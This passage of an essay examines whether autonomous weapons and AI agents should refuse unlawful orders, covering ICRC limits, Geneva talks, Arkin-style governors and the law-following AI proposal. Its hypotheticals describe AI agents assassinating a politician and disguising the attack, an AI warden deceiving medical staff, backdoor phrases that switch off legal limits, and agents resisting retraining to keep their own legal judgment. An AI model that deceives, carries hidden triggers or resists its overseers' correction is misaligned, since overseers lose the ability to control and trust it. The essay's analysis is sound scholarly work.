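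A civilian bus that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front is a lawful target during that trip and a protected object once it returns to its normal route. If a commander activates a weapon against such buses in the morning, the judgment that they are lawful targets may be out of date by the afternoon. The ICRC therefore wants to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars, tanks and warships, because their status doesn't change in this way.

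People are hard to classify because their legal status can change within seconds. A soldier who lays down his rifle and raises his hands may look to a sensor much like one about to raise his rifle and shoot. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since France and Belgium read it as surrender, while the United States and Canada read it as a wish to negotiate. A civilian stealing weapons from a base may be an ordinary thief, whom the law protects from attack, or may be helping the enemy, in which case the law lets soldiers attack him during the theft. The ICRC adds that a swarm of weapons unable to recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers could leave no survivors, which may violate the rule against denying quarter.

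For these reasons, the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It disagrees most sharply with Arkin on this point. His best case is a robot that holds fire where a frightened soldier would shoot, and the ICRC's proposed ban would prohibit that robot too.

The ICRC's limits would still give the people in the lifeboats some of the protection of Arkin's refusal, with much simpler engineering. A weapon that can recognise only warships cannot carry out an order to destroy lifeboats, and it does not have to judge whether the order is lawful. The limits would not have stopped Patzig from using his deck gun, but neither would a governor on some other weapon.

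### Does the objection survive today's AI?

Much of the technical case dates from when engineers expected to write the rules by hand. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022), by a philosopher at the US Military Academy who takes Arkin's aims seriously, gives the most careful account of why writing them is hard. It describes three difficulties.

Rules vary in how specific they are. A computer command, such as "if the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right," is completely specific. A moral rule against harming others is so abstract that it applies to wars, sports and quarrels between siblings. Legal rules range from one extreme to the other, and a machine that follows the law would have to handle all of them.

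A rule's wording may also leave its meaning open. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. This rule could be strict or require almost nothing, depending on what counts as reasonable.

Finally, applying a rule requires knowing how people have interpreted it. The 1907 Hague Regulations forbid killing enemies "treacherously". The US Army's 1956 field manual interprets this as a ban on assassination and on putting a price on an enemy's head, which few readers would guess from the text. A machine applying the rule would need to know such interpretations, which change over time.

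Schieman acknowledged that technology might overcome all this, perhaps sooner than anyone expected. Language models have since removed much of the problem. A current model can discuss what makes a precaution reasonable and explain the assassination reading of the Hague rule, because its training text includes the commentary. Programmers don't have to list every situation in advance. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 and again in 2025 that a system without emotions cannot predict other people's emotions. That argument is also weaker now, because a language model given a written description of the mother and the toy guns can infer that she is afraid and the children are playing.

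A lawful weapon would also have to extract that description from its own sensor data, possibly at night, through smoke, and against an enemy trying to fool it. It would need dependable knowledge of the law too, which the models Johns and colleagues tested did not have.

Trained systems also have a problem that Arkin's hand-written rules did not. Schieman asks whether a machine trained on many examples of lawful attacks would learn that attacking civilians is always forbidden, or only that it is forbidden when other things are equal. Machines following either rule could behave identically in testing and differ only when a target was valuable enough to outweigh the prohibition. Nobody can be sure which rule a machine has learned, because the rule can't be read off the trained network.

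The ICRC treats this opacity as a legal defect because users who cannot understand, predict or explain what a weapon will do cannot direct it at a specific target. It regards such a weapon as indiscriminate by nature, and is especially worried about weapons that go on learning after activation. Engineers must therefore choose between hand-written rules, which are predictable but too crude for the case of the mother and her children, and a trained model, which may judge that scene better but whose behaviour is harder to guarantee.

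Other objections depend little on how capable the machine is. A camera cannot show why someone stole a rifle. Enemies will hack and deceive any system they can. Hard cases of proportionality have no agreed answers, so testers could not certify that a machine gets them right. Heller's point applies here too, since soldiers face most of these problems, but a machine's mistake, unlike a soldier's, can be repeated across a thousand copies.

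The ICRC's central legal argument does not depend on the state of technology. Even if a machine assessed attacks better than any military lawyer, the person who activated it would still have the duty to assess them. Human Rights Watch likewise said in 2025 that violations of human dignity would remain even if engineers overcame the technical hurdles.

### Deaths so far, and the talks in Geneva

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous anti-personnel weapons before they are developed. Whether autonomous weapons have already killed people depends on how the term is defined. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because their victims set them off, and mines have killed a great many people.

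There is little public evidence about the use of weapons that search for human targets. In the best-known case, a UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that forces allied with the government in Tripoli, Libya, had hunted retreating fighters in 2020 with drones and autonomous weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2. The panel did not attribute any particular death to a Kargu-2 that had chosen its own target. In Ukraine, many drones can home in on a target after losing contact with their operator, but they fall outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon if a person picked the target. The ICRC's paper, first published in October 2025, still describes attacks on objects such as missiles, radars and warships as the typical present practice. An autonomous weapon more advanced than a mine has plausibly selected and killed a person, but the UN report does not establish that this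 happened in Libya.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts mines and blinding lasers. By the summer of 2026, their expert group had a draft text that required human judgment and control and prohibited weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but objected that it did not ban weapons that target people and had dropped an earlier clause limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC also warned that police forces might acquire anti-personnel weapons developed for war, a concern close to Malinowski's fear about rulers and crowds.

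The treaty's 128 member states met in Geneva in November for a review conference but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). More than 100 states had been pushing for a new law, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). But the conference works by consensus, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Early on November 21, after an all-night session, the delegates settled for a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

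The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the failure. In October it had pressed for binding rules in *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026), published on its Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog. On December 3 it published another appeal on the blog for a ban on anti-personnel weapons, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026). The expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

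## Whether refusal weakens human control, in weapons and in AI agents

Even if a machine could apply the law of war as well as a good military lawyer, some of the parties would disagree, because they object to the refusal itself or to what a perfectly law-abiding machine would leave out.

### A duty to let the machine object

Arkin based refusal on the soldier's duty to disobey unlawful orders. In 2021 the lawyers Grimal and Pollard based it on the duty to take precautions in attack, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*. That duty requires all feasible precautions, and using software becomes one once it can check an order faster and with more information than any person. They conclude that future commanders will have to use such software and respect its refusals. The software would also not face the pressures that keep soldiers obedient, such as the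 threat of a court-martial or the contempt of their comrades.

Their machine would refuse many more orders than a soldier must. It would check orders against the law of war, other treaties and the rules of engagement, and would reject even a lawful order if it found that the person giving it was acting out of revenge or fear. They leave out human dignity, which German practice treats as a limit on obedience, because nobody can quantify it.

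The software first authenticates the order. It then checks distinction, proportionality and precautions, over and over, and after that the wider law and the rules of engagement. If a check fails, it has three possible responses:

- **Passive refusal** tells the person who gave the order what is wrong and lets them give a similar order again.
- **Active refusal** rejects the order at once but leaves the way open for similar ones.
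- **Preventative refusal** rejects the order and blocks similar ones in future.

Their most extreme scenario is a nuclear launch. Two nuclear powers are at war, and the president of one orders a strike. The order reaches a submarine commander and a general in charge of other launch sites, and then all communications fail. Software on the submarine authenticates the order and checks whether the target is military, whether strategic command has authorised the expected civilian harm, and whether some other means would achieve a similar result. If another means would, the software stops the launch until it can learn more. If it finds no problem in these checks or in the rules of engagement, the order stands.

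Grimal and Pollard choose passive over preventative refusal when the software has reason to suspect that the order was malicious or that a later message has replaced it. They want strategic decisions to stay with humans and the machine to offer "a word of caution, as opposed to an absolute rebuttal", so the commander could still launch after reading the warning.

So for the most destructive order anyone could give, their machine only warns. Their legal argument supports little more than a warning in other cases too. The duty to take precautions may require a commander to consult a reliable checker, just as it may require a second look at the drone footage. But that doesn't mean the commander must follow the checker's assessment, since the commander may have information the checker lacks.

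Grimal and Pollard compare their system to the anti-stall software that corrects a pilot's mistakes. They acknowledge in a footnote that a malfunction in such a system led to the grounding of the Boeing 737 Max in 2019. Two of the planes had crashed after the software repeatedly pushed their noses down while the pilots tried to raise them. Software that can only block a shot is less dangerous, but a pilot whose missile won't fire in a dogfight may die. Grimal and Pollard also suggest that their checks might have kept the USS Vincennes from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988 by detecting its identification signal. That is a good reason to install the checks, though a clear warning might have been enough to stop the crew from firing.

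### When the weapon blocks a crime

*Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Holland Michel's 2026 essay for the Center for War Studies, starts with uncontroversial refusals, such as a chatbot declining to count to a million. A weapon that declines to bomb a target near a crowd seems just as uncontroversial, and even Amnesty International, which opposes autonomous weapons, criticizes them for being unable to refuse an illegal order.

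Holland Michel objects that preventing people from breaking the law is not the same as enabling them to comply with it, because compliance means following the law deliberately. If the weapon blocks a commander's unlawful strike, the commander has neither complied with the law nor broken it, but done what he calls "some third thing". The more explicitly designers build a weapon to enforce the law, the less its user's own choice matters, and the harder it is to meet the standards of human responsibility that lawful use is widely thought to require.

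In a contribution to UN discussions on military AI, Bode (2026) described the capacity to exercise human agency as a possible, emerging condition for complying with the law of war. If that condition takes hold, a weapon that reliably refuses unlawful orders could itself raise legal doubts, because its refusals would limit human agency.

But if Patzig ordered a drone to attack the lifeboats and it refused, the people in them would survive. He would still have made a choice, and a criminal one, since the Rome Statute punishes attempted war crimes as well as completed ones. He would lose only the power to carry it out, which the law of war never gave him a right to. An officer who would not give that order would lose nothing, because the drone would have no such order to refuse.

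Holland Michel's worry is harder to answer if human control weakens gradually. An officer who has seen the weapon catch every unlawful strike for two years may stop checking whether strikes are lawful and consider only whether the weapon will allow them. When the software then misses an unlawful strike, nobody will have judged whether it was lawful. This is only a prediction about how officers would behave.

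Someone who helped develop the concept of "meaningful human control" would probably be less worried. In remarks published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, this person says the phrase refers to "a set of processes and rules, rather than physical control over weapons systems". On that reading, a military that decides in advance what its weapons must refuse is exercising control. This answers the objection that refusal weakens the institution's control, but not the objection that it weakens the operator's, since the operator may have had no say in the rules. An override such as Arkin's would give operators that choice back, but it would also let two of them commit the crime if they were determined to.

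### The man holding up his trousers

In *Programmed to Obey*, the law professors Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may follow the law better than people do, but still oppose them. The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but never requires it, so a soldier can always decide not to shoot. A weapon that acts without human control removes that possibility.

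They take an example from Walzer, who took it from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admitted he was a poor shot, but he held his fire partly because of the trousers. He had come to shoot at "Fascists", but he saw this man as a fellow human being.

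A machine that refuses only unlawful orders, such as one with Arkin's governor, could have refused Patzig's order, but it would have fired on the soldier Orwell spared if its orders required the attack.

Shany and Shereshevsky think this freedom matters for two reasons. The first is dignity. Soldiers who can decline to shoot still choose their own acts, and the people they aim at can still hope for a reprieve, even one that comes from "sheer whim". The argument requires only that the outcome be open, not that soldiers be kind. The second reason is the scale of war. Armies now use only part of the force that the law allows, and weapons that attacked every lawful target they found could use all of it. A war without a single violation could then be far bloodier than wars are today. The second reason seems weightier because it concerns how many people die as well as how they die.

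Heller (2023) replies to arguments from compassion that anyone who counts the times a soldier spares an enemy must also count the times a soldier deliberately kills a civilian. The same reply works against the argument from choice. Orwell and Patzig both used the freedom to depart from the rules they had been given, and a machine without that freedom would have spared the lifeboats. The argument from choice is also much weaker in an artillery duel than in close combat, because a gunner ten miles away cannot see the enemy as Orwell did. Commanders could limit the scale of war by restricting the number and kind of targets through the rules of engagement, without a person deciding on every shot.

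Shany and Shereshevsky concede that their argument might not hold if autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering. It would also be weaker if engineers built weapons that sometimes held fire when the law allowed an attack. But the two see few signs that states plan to build such weapons, and programmed mercy would still follow preset rules. They find some support for a legal requirement of human control in the law of war, and more in human rights law, but admit that it is uncertain whether the requirement exists.

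Their argument is therefore a reason to keep human refusal, but not a reason to leave out the machine's. A weapon could fire only when a person has approved the target and the software has found no reason to refuse. That would preserve Orwell's choice and still block Patzig's order. But the weapon would no longer be autonomous, and it would be slower, which is a real disadvantage against an enemy whose weapons fire without human approval.

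### AI agents with government power

The same question now arises for software that carries no weapon. The two cases are also becoming harder to separate because agents based on language models are taking on intelligence analysis and battlefield management, according to *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026).

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. A "law-following" agent is designed to refuse illegal actions, both when someone orders them and when the agent finds they would be a convenient means to a lawful goal. The paper contrasts this with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when that serves the person it works for, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit.

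This idea is easy to confuse with intent alignment, which means doing what the user wants, and corrigibility, which means accepting correction and shutdown. A henchman could have both properties. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) say that agents should generally be intent-aligned, but that society needs a further limit because some users want to do bad things. They would base that limit mostly on law rather than ethics, because legislatures and courts give law a legitimacy that a company's values lack. Such an agent would refuse mainly because an order was unlawful, as Dithmar should have, rather than out of sympathy, as Orwell did when he spared the runner.

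Unlike Arkin, proponents of law-following AI do not want programmers to translate the law into code, because language models can already read it. They want the law to place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights, whereas the *Law of War Manual* holds that an object cannot have an obligation. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critical evaluation, Hernandez Delgado (2025) calls duties without rights their central innovation.

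They argue that the case is strongest where agents exercise government power. The law restrains governments largely by restraining the people who work for them. Officials can go to prison, and victims can sue some of them. An aspiring dictator also needs soldiers and civil servants to cooperate, as Malinowski points out about armies. Prison and lawsuits do not deter an AI agent. If a government replaces its staff with AI henchmen, these restraints disappear even though every law remains in force.

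O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate this with a prison warden who fakes a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay. If the warden is an AI agent, the main federal statute for such suits does not apply, because it covers only "persons". The medical staff are not liable because the agent deceived them, and the state may be immune, so the prisoner may have nobody to sue.

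O'Keefe and colleagues set their military example in 2032. A president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents, "Cyber SEAL Team Six", to assassinate her opponent. The agents learn that he will cross a bridge in Michigan in a self-driving bus. They hack the bus, steer it off the bridge and disguise the attack as the work of foreign hackers. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the order would be unlawful even if the president were immune from prosecution, and that a soldier would have a duty to disobey it, which the agents do not have today.

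They also mention agents that could operate military drones or give orders to human soldiers, and list the military among the areas with high potential for abuse. But they do not work out how an agent should judge a battlefield strike. In the shorter article, the powers O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan insist on covering are domestic, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment. Their proposal therefore supports refusing an order to murder a senator much more directly than it supports an Arkin-style check on proportionality.

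Law-following AI is also still a proposal. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises three days of discussion among more than forty scholars and is not meant to present a consensus.

### A company's refusal

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pointed out that soldiers can refuse illegal orders. This is a reason to keep people in the chain of command, and Human Rights Watch would agree with it. A soldier who refuses a clearly unlawful order is doing what the law requires. Anthropic's own refusal, in its dispute with the Pentagon, was different because the company ruled out fully autonomous weapons, a stricter limit than the law sets.

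A model that refused only illegal orders could in principle satisfy the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use", even inside an autonomous weapon. It would not have settled this dispute, though, because the two sides would still have had to agree on who decides what is lawful when the model and the Pentagon disagree.

Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, objects that drawing the line at unsupervised systems suggests that the mere presence of a person who authorises the attack is the main safeguard. Amodei's point has the same limit. An officer who has a few seconds to approve each target on a list compiled by software has every right to refuse an unlawful one but may be unable to recognise it.

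### How far the comparison holds

For an AI agent, as for a drone, refusing to act is different from resisting a stop command. An agent that refuses to hack the senator's bus can still let its operators shut it down, so law-following and corrigibility are compatible in most cases. They conflict when the correction serves a crime. Suppose the president responds to the refusal by ordering technicians to retrain the agents to comply next time. The agents would have to escape human control to keep following the law, because accepting the retraining would let the president go ahead with the assassination.

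Accepting the retraining seems the better design, because an agent that resists whenever it believes the law is on its side will sometimes be wrong, and nobody could then correct it. But the final safeguard then has to be outside the agent, with people whom the president cannot simply replace. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund government agents only if the government first proves that they follow the law. They also warn about hidden backdoors, such as a secret phrase that switches the legal limits off, whereas Arkin's override at least needed two people and sent a report.

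Someone must also write the rules or decide how to interpret them. In another of Grimal and Pollard's scenarios, a robot soldier is ordered to obtain information "by any means necessary", and they want it to refuse to torture. But they recall that the US government under George W. Bush narrowed its definition of torture to justify harsh interrogations, and a robot using that definition would have had no grounds to refuse them. Their solution is to rank treaties above national doctrine. AI agents in domestic government raise the same problem, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan leave open whether a law-following requirement would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. An agent that must accept the president's interpretation will refuse very little that the president wants.

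The comparison between weapons and AI agents is weaker when inaction can cause harm. A weapon can usually hold fire when the lawfulness of an attack is unclear, and Arkin was content with a system that could err only by not firing. Missile defence is an exception, since people may die if the system doesn't fire. For a government AI agent, though, such exceptions are routine. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a warden harmed a prisoner by withholding medicine. An agent that stopped supplying a drug whenever the rules were unclear could do the same harm while trying to obey the law, so refusing when in doubt is a bad rule for such an agent, even if it is tolerable for a missile. O'Keefe and colleagues are open to letting agents run some legal risk, and expect them to consult human lawyers in hard cases.

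Civil law is also much wider than the rules on attack, and less settled in places. O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, the law on civil wrongs, rather than asking agents to obey every law perfectly. Within that core, some orders, such as the attack on the bus, are as clearly unlawful as shelling lifeboats, but others are less clear. Judges can disagree about whether a search needs a warrant, and an agent that refuses to carry out the search has taken a side. The soldier's rule would avoid this by presuming that orders are lawful unless they are clearly not. It would stop the assassination but allow subtler abuses, such as tax audits that quietly single out the president's opponents.

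The last difference is that a soldier can be put on trial. Soldiers who wrongly refuse an order risk a court-martial, and those who obey a criminal one risk conviction, as happened to Dithmar and Boldt. An AI agent cannot be punished, and O'Keefe and colleagues treat this as a reason to build refusal in, since threats will not work on it. They are right, but a trial also lets a court decide whether a refusal was justified. Grimal and Pollard note that a penalty such as docked pay would hardly motivate a robot, and that the simple answer to a wrongful refusal is to reprogram the machine. A government could also privately reprogram a machine that had rightly refused, without any judge learning of the order.
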